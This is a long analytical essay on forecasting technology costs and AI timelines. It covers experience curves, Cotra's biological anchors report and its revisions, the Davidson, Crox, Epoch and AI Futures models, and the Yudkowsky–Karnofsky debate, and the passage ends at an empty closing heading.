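In 1936, Theodore Wright observed that aeroplanes became cheaper as factories built more of them. Wright's law, also called the experience curve, generalises this to

cost per unit = c × Z^(−w)

where Z is the total number of units produced so far and c and w are constants. Each doubling of Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated w at 0.38 for solar panels, which means a fall of 23% per doubling. For transistors they found 44%, and for wind turbines only 5%.

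A test of Wright's law on 51 products used six years of past data to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, then compared the forecasts with actual costs. Wright's law did only slightly better than assuming that costs fall by a constant percentage each year, a simpler method that *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) had tested earlier. The Wright's law forecasts also had the advantage of using actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would not have.

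The two methods give similar forecasts because total production usually grows at a steady percentage rate. If it grows by r a year and costs fall by m a year, both measured in logarithms, then w is m / r. The data therefore can't show whether experience or the passing of time lowered the cost. Lower costs may also cause higher production, since people buy more of a cheaper product. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established that production causes costs to fall.

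Forecast errors grow quickly with time. In their simplest model, the expected squared error in the logarithm of cost after t years is

v × (t + t² / m)

where v is the variance of yearly changes and m is now the number of past yearly changes used to make the forecast. The first term comes from future surprises and the second from not knowing the true trend. With five past changes and the variance they measured for solar panels, the typical error is about 18% after one year and a factor of 2.3 after ten.

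Real forecasts may be less accurate than this. Lafond and colleagues took their products from published experience curves and kept only those with a clear rate of improvement, so products that had become more expensive were mostly missing.

France built 58 similar reactors for a single state-owned utility, which should have helped to lower costs as builders gained experience. Instead, costs rose. In *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010), Arnulf Grubler estimated that the construction cost per kilowatt more than tripled after adjusting for inflation. In 2012, the French national audit office published figures showing a smaller increase, from about €1,070 per kilowatt at Fessenheim, the first plant in the series, to €2,060 at Chooz and €1,370 at Civaux, the last two. Reactors had become larger and safety rules stricter, so some of the increase paid for a different product.

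### What carries over to AI

Writers on AI have mostly used these programmes to ask how much a country could spend. Berg and Ho (2025) calculate in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of US economic output in its most expensive year and that NASA took 0.8% at the height of Apollo. NASA's share would be about $244 billion a year today, which they estimate could pay for a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, some 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4.

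The calculation gives a possible budget but doesn't show whether a model trained with that much compute would have any particular ability. It also assumes the project would use nearly all the chips in one 100-day run. Berg and Ho acknowledge that such a large increase would first need time-consuming experiments and trial runs, and suggest that this may partly explain why GPT-4.5 took more time and effort than expected.

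The RAND results apply best to the first system with a new ability, because much of its technology would be unproven and nobody could fully define the project beforehand. Early estimates were about half the actual cost under these conditions. A developer repeating a known method is closer to a firm building a standard plant, and should be able to estimate the cost well. DeepSeek-V3's reported training cost, for example, is for a method that its developers had already worked out.

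AI developers do have an advantage in testing, because they can train many small models before a large one. The Marin team did this and forecast loss accurately. Merrow and colleagues found no relationship between the type or size of a firm's pilot plants and the accuracy of its estimates, though missing data weakened that test. The Marin team was also predicting loss for a method it already knew. Small runs are less useful for estimating the compute needed for a new ability, and they can mislead when the benefit of a method depends on scale.

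Failure is also cheaper when the equipment has other uses. The owner of a chemical plant that doesn't work may recover only its scrap value, but a company whose training run fails can use the same chips for another model the next day. GPT-4's final training run cost about a twentieth as much as the hardware it used, so a failed run would have wasted time and money but left most of the hardware's value intact.

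The greatest difference is that an engineering programme has a set target, such as a chemical plant's design capacity or the safe return of Apollo's crew. An AI developer can decide how much to spend, train the best model possible for that amount and release the result. A project that goes badly may then stay within its budget but produce a weaker model. Spending records would show no overrun, even though the ability the developer originally wanted had turned out to cost more than expected. RAND could detect this problem in the plants it studied only because each had a stated capacity to compare with its output.

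Experience curves are more relevant to the falling cost of existing abilities. The data have the same weakness, because training compute and knowledge of better methods have both grown steadily. A forecaster who extends the past trend assumes that both will keep growing steadily. If spending on compute levelled off, the forecaster could not tell from the trend alone how much of the fall in costs would stop with it.

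## Forecasting advanced AI from compute requirements

A forecaster who thinks that computation is the main obstacle to some kind of AI can turn a resource estimate into a date. The forecaster estimates how much compute the system would need with today's methods, then finds the year in which developers' effective compute, which grows with both budgets and better methods, will reach that amount. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, a gap of n orders of magnitude closes after

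t = n / log₁₀(g)

years. Effective compute has a past record that a forecaster can extend. A system that nobody has built has no such record, so forecasters have had to estimate its requirement from something else. Many have started from the human brain.

### Computers as fast as a brain

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about 10^13 operations a second to match a brain, and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later put the figure at 2 × 10^16, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by 2023.

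Computers passed Moravec's figure long ago. While training DeepSeek-V3, each H800 chip averaged about 3 × 10^14 operations a second, about 30 times Moravec's estimate for the brain. DeepSeek still had to run 2,048 of these chips for nearly two months. Kurzweil's date for the hardware was too early. Epoch AI assumed that one dollar bought 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2023. At that price, $1,000 would have paid for about five and a half hours on a machine as fast as the one Kurzweil predicted.

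Both forecasts estimated the compute needed to run a mind. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that forecasts of this kind left out the compute needed to find the right program to run. For a neural network, most of that compute goes to training.

### The biological anchors report

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to estimate how much compute it would take to train a single transformative AI (TAI) model using the methods of 2020, and when a developer could afford it. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

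She started from an estimate that the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP a second. Things that people design tend to be less efficient than their counterparts in nature, so she assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much. She then calculated the training compute as

F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, which she put at about 3 × 10^14. K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train that many parameters. The constants K and α come from theory and earlier scaling experiments.

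H is the effective horizon length, which is how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether a change made it better or worse. It is about one second for predicting the next word and about 30 million seconds for a skill that takes a year to show results, so training the model in that skill takes about 30 million times as much compute. Cotra thought any horizon length from one second to several years was plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

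She used six anchors, three of them versions of this formula with different horizons:

| Anchor | What it assumes training will take | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much compute as a brain uses from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^31 | 15% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and a long horizon | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
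| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% was for the possibility that all six were too low. Epoch AI's summary of the report gives slightly different medians for three of the anchors: 10^32 for the short horizon, 10^33 for the genome and 10^37 for the long horizon.

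These figures depend heavily on judgment. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP a second for 32 years performs about 10^24 FLOP, but Cotra's lifetime anchor is 10,000 times higher. She raised it partly because machine learning models had always needed more experience than people to learn a task, and partly because someone would probably have built a transformative model already if 10^24 FLOP were enough. Her caution was justified, since developers have passed 10^26 FLOP without building one. But her adjustment leaves the anchor only loosely tied to the brain.

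### How Cotra reached 2050

To turn the requirement into a date, Cotra also had to estimate the price of computation, the amount a developer would spend, and algorithmic progress. She assumed that the price would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would rise rapidly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the output of the world's largest economy.

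Cotra's method gave a 10% chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Holden Karnofsky argued in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method was useful for setting limits on the date, and agreed with most of the criticisms of its details.

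Cotra had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other input. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, in which compute requirements halved every 16 months. She also used a summary of Katja Grace's older comparison of six fields, which suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

She then assumed slower progress than the study had found. Researchers can work directly on a clear target such as recognising photographs, but nobody could measure progress towards a transformative model in the same way. Such a model might also depend on separate advances in vision, language and movement. She assumed halving times of 2 to 3.5 years, or 1.2- to 1.4-fold progress a year, compared with about 1.7-fold in the study. She also assumed a total fall of between 100-fold and 100,000-fold. Both assumptions varied by anchor.

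### Revisions between 2022 and 2025

In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast earlier, to 2040, and raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%. She now thought that a model able to automate most AI research would be enough, because it would speed up the remaining work. Such a model could be smaller than one that automates all of science, and would need less training on tasks with long horizons. She also found that she had underestimated by nearly a factor of ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Most of these changes were to the estimated compute requirement or the forecast's starting point.

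The Chinchilla result, by contrast, raised the estimated data requirement. The 2020 report had assumed that data needs grow as the 0.8 power of model size, while under the Chinchilla rule they grow in direct proportion. Extrapolating from GPT-3 under the 2020 assumption gives about 10^14 training tokens for a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters. The Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives 6 × 10^15, about 50 times as many.

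Readers of Cotra's update found this odd, since Chinchilla had reduced the compute needed to reach any given loss. It happened because her method fixes the model's size instead of its performance. A forecaster who started from a target loss would have lowered the requirement.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model added links between AI progress and the economy. In the model, investment rises and research speeds up as AI systems automate more tasks. Davidson assumed that automating all economic tasks would take 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, automating 20% would take 10,000 times less, and automating 1% would take a million times less. With its standard settings, the model predicted full automation around 2040.

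In 2025, John Crox updated two parts of Davidson's model. He raised the growth in effective compute from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year, using newer figures from Epoch AI. He also lowered the compute required for full automation. He guessed that the AI systems of late 2024, trained with about 10^27 effective FLOP, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Using Davidson's spacing between levels of automation, he then put the requirement for full automation at 2 × 10^32 FLOP, 5,000 times less than in Davidson's model.

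| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox settled on about 2030 after allowing for a slowdown in growth and a range of scenarios. The lower requirement brought the date forward by more than the faster growth did, but it is less well supported. Crox acknowledged that the 2.5% was hard to support with data and thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable. In Crox's most aggressive scenario, AI would automate every task by the end of 2026, which had not happened by early December.

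### Why two accounts of the error differ

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander judged that Cotra's forecast had been right about most things, including the importance of compute, and fairly close on spending and prices. In his account, the forecast was about twenty years too late mainly because Cotra had assumed algorithmic progress of 30% a year when it was really 200%.

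Alexander and Crox both drew on Epoch AI's data, but their figures for yearly growth differ. Dividing each total by its algorithmic part shows where:

| | Alexander, assumed | Alexander, observed | Crox, assumed | Crox, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 | 2.5 | 12 |

(The 3.6 in Alexander's figures is both the total growth that forecasters had assumed and the observed growth in physical compute alone, which is a coincidence.)

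The observed totals are close, since both include threefold algorithmic progress and differ only in their estimates of how fast physical compute grew. The larger disagreement is over what the forecasters had assumed. Crox's 2.5 comes from the standard settings of Davidson's model, in which the share of world output spent on AI chips grows 19% a year, the share of chips used for the largest training run grows 55%, and the economy grows 3%. Together these give 1.9-fold growth in compute, before a small gain from better chips.

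Cotra's long-run assumptions are that compute prices halve every two and a half years, spending doubles every two years, and algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year. Together, these make effective compute grow about 2.4-fold a year. Spending would have to grow about 2.1-fold a year, instead of 1.4-fold, to reach Alexander's 3.6-fold. Cotra expected spending to rise faster before 2025, so Alexander's figure probably describes those early years and the 2.4-fold figure describes the decades after.

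The share of the forecasting error due to algorithms depends on this choice. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7, but only a little over half of the gap between 2.5 and 12. By Crox's figures, the forecasters also badly underestimated growth in physical compute.

The Astral Codex Ten review also says that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. In Crox's calculation, those numbers alone gave late 2034, and the rest of the change came from the lower requirement.

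### Growth rates against requirements

Alexander describes the distance to be covered as twelve orders of magnitude. The formula for t gives the number of years needed at each rate, and the outer columns show a requirement 100 times lower or higher:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | 10 orders of magnitude | 12 orders | 14 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 25.1 | 30.2 | 35.2 |
| 3.6-fold | 18.0 | 21.6 | 25.2 |
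| 10.7-fold | 9.7 | 11.7 | 13.6 |
| 12-fold | 9.3 | 11.1 | 13.0 |

Counting from 2020, the date in the middle column is late 2041 at 3.6-fold annual growth and 2031 at 10.7-fold, almost ten years earlier. A hundredfold error in the requirement changes the date by 3.6 years at the slower rate and by less than two at the faster one. The requirement would have to be about 5.5 orders of magnitude too high to delay the date by ten years at the slower rate.

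However, errors that large are possible. Cotra's short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes more than twelve years to cover at 3.6-fold growth a year and nearly seven at 10.7-fold. The Astral Codex Ten review says the choice of horizon matters little compared with the growth rate, but the choice made little difference to Cotra's median only because the high and low anchors roughly cancelled out.

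Cotra assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had measured, but this contributed less to the error than their measurement did. If she had used their 16-month halving time unchanged, growth would have been about 4.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, and the twelve orders of magnitude would have taken 18 years instead of 21.6.

The table assumes that growth never slows. Cotra set limits on all three trends, which is one reason her median was later than 2041. The observed threefold rate of algorithmic progress is also uncertain. If the true rate were tenfold, as Anson Ho guesses, algorithmic progress and 3.6-fold annual growth in physical compute would together close the same gap in under eight years.

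Cotra's model used single values for the rates of progress in prices and algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research pointed out that this made the forecast too confident, and that ranges would have been better. With a wide range for algorithmic progress, the model would have assigned more probability to early dates. Instead, it assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters' current median.

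### A requirement based on human text

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, estimates how much compute it would take to train a model whose writing an expert could hardly tell from a human's, without reference to the brain. Epoch AI had scientific papers in mind, since a model that could write them convincingly could probably do much of the work of research.

The calculation uses the Chinchilla formula, in which the loss above the floor E measures how far the model's predictions are from the true pattern of human text. An ideal judge who reads the model's output gains, on average, that much evidence per token that a machine wrote it. As the excess loss falls, the judge has to read more text to be sure.

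Epoch AI guessed that a model would be transformative if a human judge needed somewhere between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens to identify it, and that people need about 53 times as much text as an ideal judge. Taking the middle of the first range, about 21,000 tokens, an ideal judge would need 400. For that judge to be 90% sure after 400 tokens, having started with no opinion, the excess loss must be

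ln 9 / 400 ≈ 0.0055

With the constants that Epoch AI used, reaching this loss takes at least about 10^34 FLOP. Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fitting mistake in the Chinchilla paper, and with their constants the minimum is about 8 × 10^31 FLOP, or 150 times less. Epoch AI allowed for errors in the constants by giving each one a range.

Epoch AI treats the result as a soft upper limit, because someone may find a way to automate research that takes less compute than imitating human text. It therefore lowered the requirement toward 10^25 FLOP, roughly the compute used in the largest training run at the time. A requirement of 10^34 FLOP, for example, becomes about 3 × 10^31 FLOP.

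Epoch AI estimated algorithmic progress by starting from a rate of about 2.5-fold a year in computer vision and adjusting it for other kinds of model. The median date for transformative AI was 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. Epoch AI said that these dates came from extending trends and did not represent its overall view.

The approach relies on uncertain estimates about human judges instead of uncertain estimates about the brain. Epoch AI had no reliable data on how quickly trained people can spot a model's writing, and took both the figure of 53 and the token range from internal polls. The approach also assumes that the formula holds at a loss much closer to the lowest possible value than any in the original experiments.

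### A requirement based on work that AI already does

The AI Futures Model, built by the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, starts from the performance of existing systems. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The original version derived the requirement from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated how time horizons grow with effective compute and extended the trend to the time horizon they thought an Automated Coder would need.

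They later described two serious weaknesses in this method. Nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about how much the trend will speed up, and small differences in that assumption can change the predicted date a lot.

Their latest update, from 2026, therefore adds two other measures, company revenue and coding uplift, and gives uplift the most weight. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, so an uplift of 1 means no help at all. In the simplest version, the amount above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

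t = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the uplift today, U is the uplift expected from an Automated Coder and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median values are 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 months for d, which give 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

| Change to Kokotajlo's values | Months to an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 |
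| Uplift today of 1.04 | 44 |

Raising the final target by more than half adds only about four months. The present uplift matters much more, and it is hard to measure. The value of 1.04 is the low end of a METR study, which METR thought was biased downwards. Employees' answers averaged 4 in an internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026. Anthropic's surveys suggest a doubling time of about two months, or 3.5 after correcting for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo used five months, partly because other researchers thought progress was slower.

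For Kokotajlo, all three measures gave nearly the same date. Their agreement is limited support for that date, because he chose the inputs for each measure, and the team says its existing views may have influenced such choices. As another check, the team compared events with its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* and found that progress was running at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

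With inputs from a third forecaster, Brendan, the full model gives a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan lowered these to 60% and 80% to allow for things the model leaves out. The team assumes in all its forecasts that development goes as fast as technically possible, with no government intervention to slow it.

The forecasting model still uses effective compute to link these measures to dates, and assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same amount to an AI model's score on Epoch AI's capability index. But Kokotajlo and colleagues now doubt that a single figure for training compute can determine what an AI model can do. For example, a forecast that counts only training compute would miss the gains from using more compute for each answer.

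## Can a requirement be estimated before the method is known?

A forecast based on a compute requirement needs a figure for a system that nobody has built. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues that no one can give a useful figure before knowing roughly how the system will work. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The essay is an imagined conversation in which Yudkowsky argues with Hans Moravec in 1988, an anonymous forecaster in 2006 and Open Philanthropy in 2020. Open Philanthropy's lines are his guesses at what it would say.

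### Four premises

The argument has four premises:

1. The compute needed to build AGI depends on how much the builders know about intelligence and computer science.
2. That knowledge grows over time, but nobody can graph its growth. Counting scientific papers, for example, is a poor measure of understanding.
3. Nobody knows how much compute AGI would take at any given level of knowledge.
4. Brains and AI systems use computation so differently that facts about the brain cannot fill the gap.

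Forecasters can graph the compute that developers have, but they don't know how K will change or what R(A, K) is at any K. Yudkowsky accepts that the requirement falls while the available compute rises, so the two lines should eventually cross, but he denies that anyone can predict when.

He illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the disaster would happen without knowing today's minimum IQ.

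The imagined Moravec replies that when computing power grows exponentially, even a thousandfold error in the starting level shifts the date by only about ten years. Yudkowsky answers that this works only if the forecaster has estimated the right quantity. Moravec estimated the speed needed to run a brain. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, two years ahead of his forecast, but AGI did not follow.

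### The 20-watt comparison

Yudkowsky argues against forecasting AGI from the brain's computation because, if that inference were valid, the same inference from the brain's energy use would be valid too. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI should also need 20 watts, or that it would arrive once engineers could supply a computer with that much power.

He thinks the computational version only looks better because people know less about it, and writes that "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". People can see that neurons and transistors use energy in completely different ways, but they don't know how the brain uses computation or how the first AGI will.

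Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that power and computation are not alike. He would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI systematically improved as it used more power, if AI had shown insect-like abilities while using about as much power as an insect, and if no better measure were available. He thinks computation comes much closer to meeting these conditions. He also sees more reason to expect scientists to match the brain's efficiency in software than in hardware.

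Scaling laws support part of this reply, because they relate compute to performance over many orders of magnitude. They show that more compute helps, but not how much is enough for AGI. To estimate that amount, forecasters still depend on loose comparisons with living things. Cotra compared a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft with a honeybee, because the two used similar amounts of computation and seemed about equally impressive. Scott Alexander wrote "I have no idea what this means" about this comparison in *Biological Anchors* (2022), his review of the debate.

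Cotra also compared human designs with natural ones, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, to judge how much less efficient an AI system might be than a brain. In a comment that Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422* (2026), David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons had little to do with machine learning in 2020 and would have come out nearly the same twenty years earlier or later.

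That is a serious objection to an estimate of what AGI would take with 2020 methods, because the true requirement depends on K and these comparisons do not. However, it applies to only part of Cotra's calculation, because she took the amount of training data per parameter partly from scaling experiments, which reflected the methods of the time.

### Little information, or too high?

Yudkowsky concludes that biological estimates carry almost no information about when AGI will arrive. He also concludes that they are predictably too high, because as knowledge accumulates, later builders will find methods that need less compute.

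These conclusions pull against each other. Suppose a forecaster's estimate of the requirement with 2020 methods is too high by e orders of magnitude, where a negative e means that it is too low. Suppose also that new knowledge lowers the true requirement by p orders of magnitude before anyone builds AGI. The estimate then exceeds the final requirement by

e + p

orders of magnitude. The fall p cannot be negative, so the estimate is predictably too high if e is zero or positive. But if the estimate carries no information, nobody knows even the sign of e. An estimate that starts five orders of magnitude too low will still be two too low after knowledge has cut the requirement a thousandfold.

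In Yudkowsky's imagined dialogue, Open Philanthropy raises a version of this objection, and he concedes that "there's some justice to that". He replies that the biological estimate provides very little information, and that he thinks Cotra's dates are too late because of his own view of AI, which doesn't depend on that estimate. He repeated this in December 2025 in the discussion of his post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. His summary of his reply to Cotra began, "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false". He included the claim that her dates were too late only because people who ask for a forecast also want to know the direction of the error.

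Stated this way, the conclusions are compatible, but the second needs separate evidence. Cotra had already assumed that better methods would cut the requirement by between 100-fold and 100,000-fold. For her estimate to be predictably too high, the requirement would have to fall further or faster than she assumed.

The second conclusion must also account for estimates that rose as people learned more. Frisch and Peierls estimated the critical mass of uranium-235 at 0.6 kilograms, but the true value is 46 kilograms, an e of about −1.9. RAND's early estimates for pioneer plants averaged half the final cost, an e of about −0.3. Moravec's estimate is the most relevant case because it left out the compute needed for training.

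Open Philanthropy's character asks why Moravec should not have concluded in 1988, by the same reasoning, that his estimate was too high and that AGI would come before 2010. Yudkowsky admits this criticism has some weight. He did argue that way as a teenager, and had a T-shirt spray-painted with "Singularity 2005" at a science fiction convention. He now thinks the right answer to Moravec was "I don't know". He also points out that most AI programs of the 1980s had no long training stage. Programmers could run a chess program, which searched through possible moves, without training it first. Moravec therefore had little reason to include training in his estimate, since long training runs only became normal decades later.

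The second conclusion therefore holds for the true requirement, which can only fall, but not for estimates in general. It is easier to predict whether an estimate is too high or too low when it is for a method that would probably work but is very wasteful. In 2006, someone estimated that repeating the evolution of the human brain would take about 10^43 operations. Yudkowsky dismissed the figure as far too high, because the method's main attraction was that it required no understanding of how to design a mind. Moravec's estimate covered running a brain but included no method of producing one, so it could easily be too low.

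Yudkowsky suggests that readers who insist on using biology place the requirement between the compute used by evolution and the compute used by one brain. The requirement should fall towards the brain's figure as builders learn more. He estimates that gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of parameters used to train neural networks) had already lowered it by ten orders of magnitude. He doesn't recommend this as a forecasting method, since it doesn't show how quickly the requirement will fall.

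### A limit on the date

Karnofsky thinks most of the essay attacks an assumption Cotra never made, that developers would build transformative AI by training an enormous neural network. She estimated when they could afford to do so, and reasoned that by then somebody would plausibly have succeeded by that route or a cheaper one. As Karnofsky had argued in Cold Takes, this gives a date by which transformative AI is likely to exist, without predicting the method.

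He defends even the evolution estimate, arguing that people can probably use computation at least as effectively as evolution did. According to Karnofsky, that estimate alone still implied about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century.

The limit holds only if the expensive route would work. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, because he suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving at around the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that a design not too different from GPT would probably succeed, given enough compute and decades of further innovation.

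Events since then favour Karnofsky. GPT-5 and other models based on the Transformer are much more capable than GPT-4. But their developers also added reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning. Nobody has trained an unmodified GPT model the size of a brain, so Yudkowsky's exact prediction remains untested.

If 2050 was a soft upper limit, the median forecast should have been earlier. Cotra recognised this, but thought that other obstacles, such as a lack of suitable data or the time needed for testing, could cause delays. She judged that the two effects roughly balanced, so she treated 2050 as a central estimate. Karnofsky's median was about 2060, because he moves such forecasts later when the positive evidence is weak. The argument about methods that need fewer resources does not support either date as a median.

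Some people treated 2050 as a neutral starting point that anyone unsure of their own views should move towards. Yudkowsky objects that a wide spread of dates is not always a modest forecast. A forecast with a median of 50,000 years from now is extremely spread out, yet it implies near certainty that AGI will not arrive within a thousand years. Karnofsky partly agrees, writing that the report gives people who expect early AGI on other grounds no positive reason to change their minds.

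Yudkowsky also suspected that the 2050 date came more from psychology than from calculation. He cites Platt's law, the writer Charles Platt's remark that people always forecast AI thirty years ahead. Cotra's unrounded median was 32 years ahead, and Moravec's date was 22 years ahead. Matthew Barnett fitted a line to past forecasts and got a gap of more than 30 years for a forecast made in 2020. After he removed forecasts beyond 2100, the median gap was 25 years. The pattern is too loose to show that Cotra's result came from habit. Karnofsky adds that "a few decades" has been a reasonable guess for the past few decades.

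### Smooth progress and new methods

Cotra's model allowed for better methods by assuming that the compute requirement would halve every two to three years or so. Yudkowsky thinks this misses the main way that requirements change. In his view, the builders of AGI in 2040 would have a different method that uses computation differently, rather than a more efficient version of hers.

Alexander makes a similar point with an invented Victorian scientist, who notices that the Moon travels through space and is much larger than any ship. The scientist extrapolates the growth in ship size and predicts that ships will be as big as the Moon, and so able to travel through space, in 2052. But Alexander thinks AI is different in that compute can partly replace knowledge, because someone with enough compute could in principle rerun evolution without understanding how to design a mind.

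The researcher Carl Shulman defended the emphasis on compute in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that the compute used for AI had grown by many orders of magnitude and the amount of human research by only a few. More compute also helps researchers find better methods, because they can run more experiments and try ideas that only work at large scale.

Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, asked how this could be true of particular methods. She asked whether the search techniques in old chess programs could match AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, with any reasonable amount of extra compute, and whether an early chatbot like Eliza could ever match GPT-3.

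Mark Xu replied that each method has a range in which more compute helps, followed by steeply diminishing returns. Within an older method's range, a newer method performs fairly similarly, and its main advantage is that it keeps improving beyond that range. If researchers found each new method soon after they had the compute to use it, progress could look smooth even though no single method could have produced all of it. Kosoy found it suspicious that the same trend would continue across very different algorithms.

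Xu's account fits the evidence on LSTMs and Transformers, where the performance gap widens as compute grows. But it implies that a forecaster who uses a smooth rate is assuming the next method will arrive in time to maintain that rate. Karnofsky would not bet confidently on a new paradigm taking over by 2040. Deep learning had led the field for nearly a decade, and the more frequent changes of approach before 2012 probably reflected slower progress.

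### Two backtests

Yudkowsky tested the assumption by applying Cotra's rate to the past. At that rate, the compute required would have halved about once between 2017 and GPT-2's release in 2019, so methods from before the Transformer should have matched GPT-2 with only twice the compute. It would have halved three or four times in the decade or so between 2006 and AlphaGo, so 2006 methods should have reached professional level at Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. Yudkowsky expected readers to find both results absurd.

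The evidence supports him on GPT-2. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gap between LSTMs and modern Transformers in tiny models, and estimated a 352-fold gain from the switch at 2023 scale. GPT-2's scale falls between the two. Every run in their experiments used less than 10^18 FLOP, while a single pass of the largest GPT-2 through 9 billion tokens, the size of an open copy of its training text, takes about 8 × 10^19. An estimate of twofold is therefore probably too low by a factor of at least four, and perhaps by much more, although better tuning of large LSTMs might narrow the gap.

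This objection is weaker against smooth rates in general than against Cotra's particular rate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate 2.7-fold a year, which gives about 7.3-fold over two years, close to the gap in tiny models. Yudkowsky also chose a short period around one of the largest known improvements, so any long-run average would look too low there.

Yudkowsky gives no measurement for Go. Xu suggested that AlphaGo's advantage over older search methods might be only about tenfold at small amounts of compute, but said they had no idea whether this was true. The nearest evidence comes from chess. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Cotra on her report, compared Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship, with Stockfish 8, an engine from about twenty years later.

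With the newer algorithms, a team could have won in 1995 using about 50 times less compute than the winner. This means the compute needed halved about every 3.5 years, which is at the slow end of Cotra's range. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by much more, well over 1,000-fold. But in the reverse comparison, Christiano wrote that "you basically just can't scale old algorithms up to modern performance".

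The Go backtest runs in this second direction, from old methods to new performance, so the chess results suggest that 8 to 16 times is far too low, but they don't show what the right number is. In principle, a 2006 programmer could have played perfect Go by searching every possible game, but this would have taken far more compute than exists in the world.

The direction of the comparison matters just as much for AGI. Historical rates mostly describe how quickly the compute needed for an existing ability falls. Cotra needed to estimate the compute a future ability would require with 2020 methods, which is like estimating the compute needed to reach 2015 chess performance with 1995 algorithms. If 2020 methods stop improving with added compute before they reach AGI, the requirement could be enormous, and a new method could cut it by many orders of magnitude at once. A steady halving time would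 not describe the initial requirement or that sudden drop.

Yudkowsky chose mixture of experts as an example of a change that might upset Cotra's calculation. He did not expect it to go anywhere, and said he would not have drawn attention to it otherwise. It later became standard in leading models, including DeepSeek-V3. Estimates of its compute-equivalent gain range from a constant factor of 2 to more than 7 in large runs. If compute requirements halve every two to three years, a sevenfold gain would take about six to eight years. If efficiency improves threefold a year, it would take less than two, so a forecast that assumed faster steady progress could account for the gain. His mistake about the method fits his wider claim that even people who follow the field closely cannot tell which ideas will matter.

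### What the missed date shows

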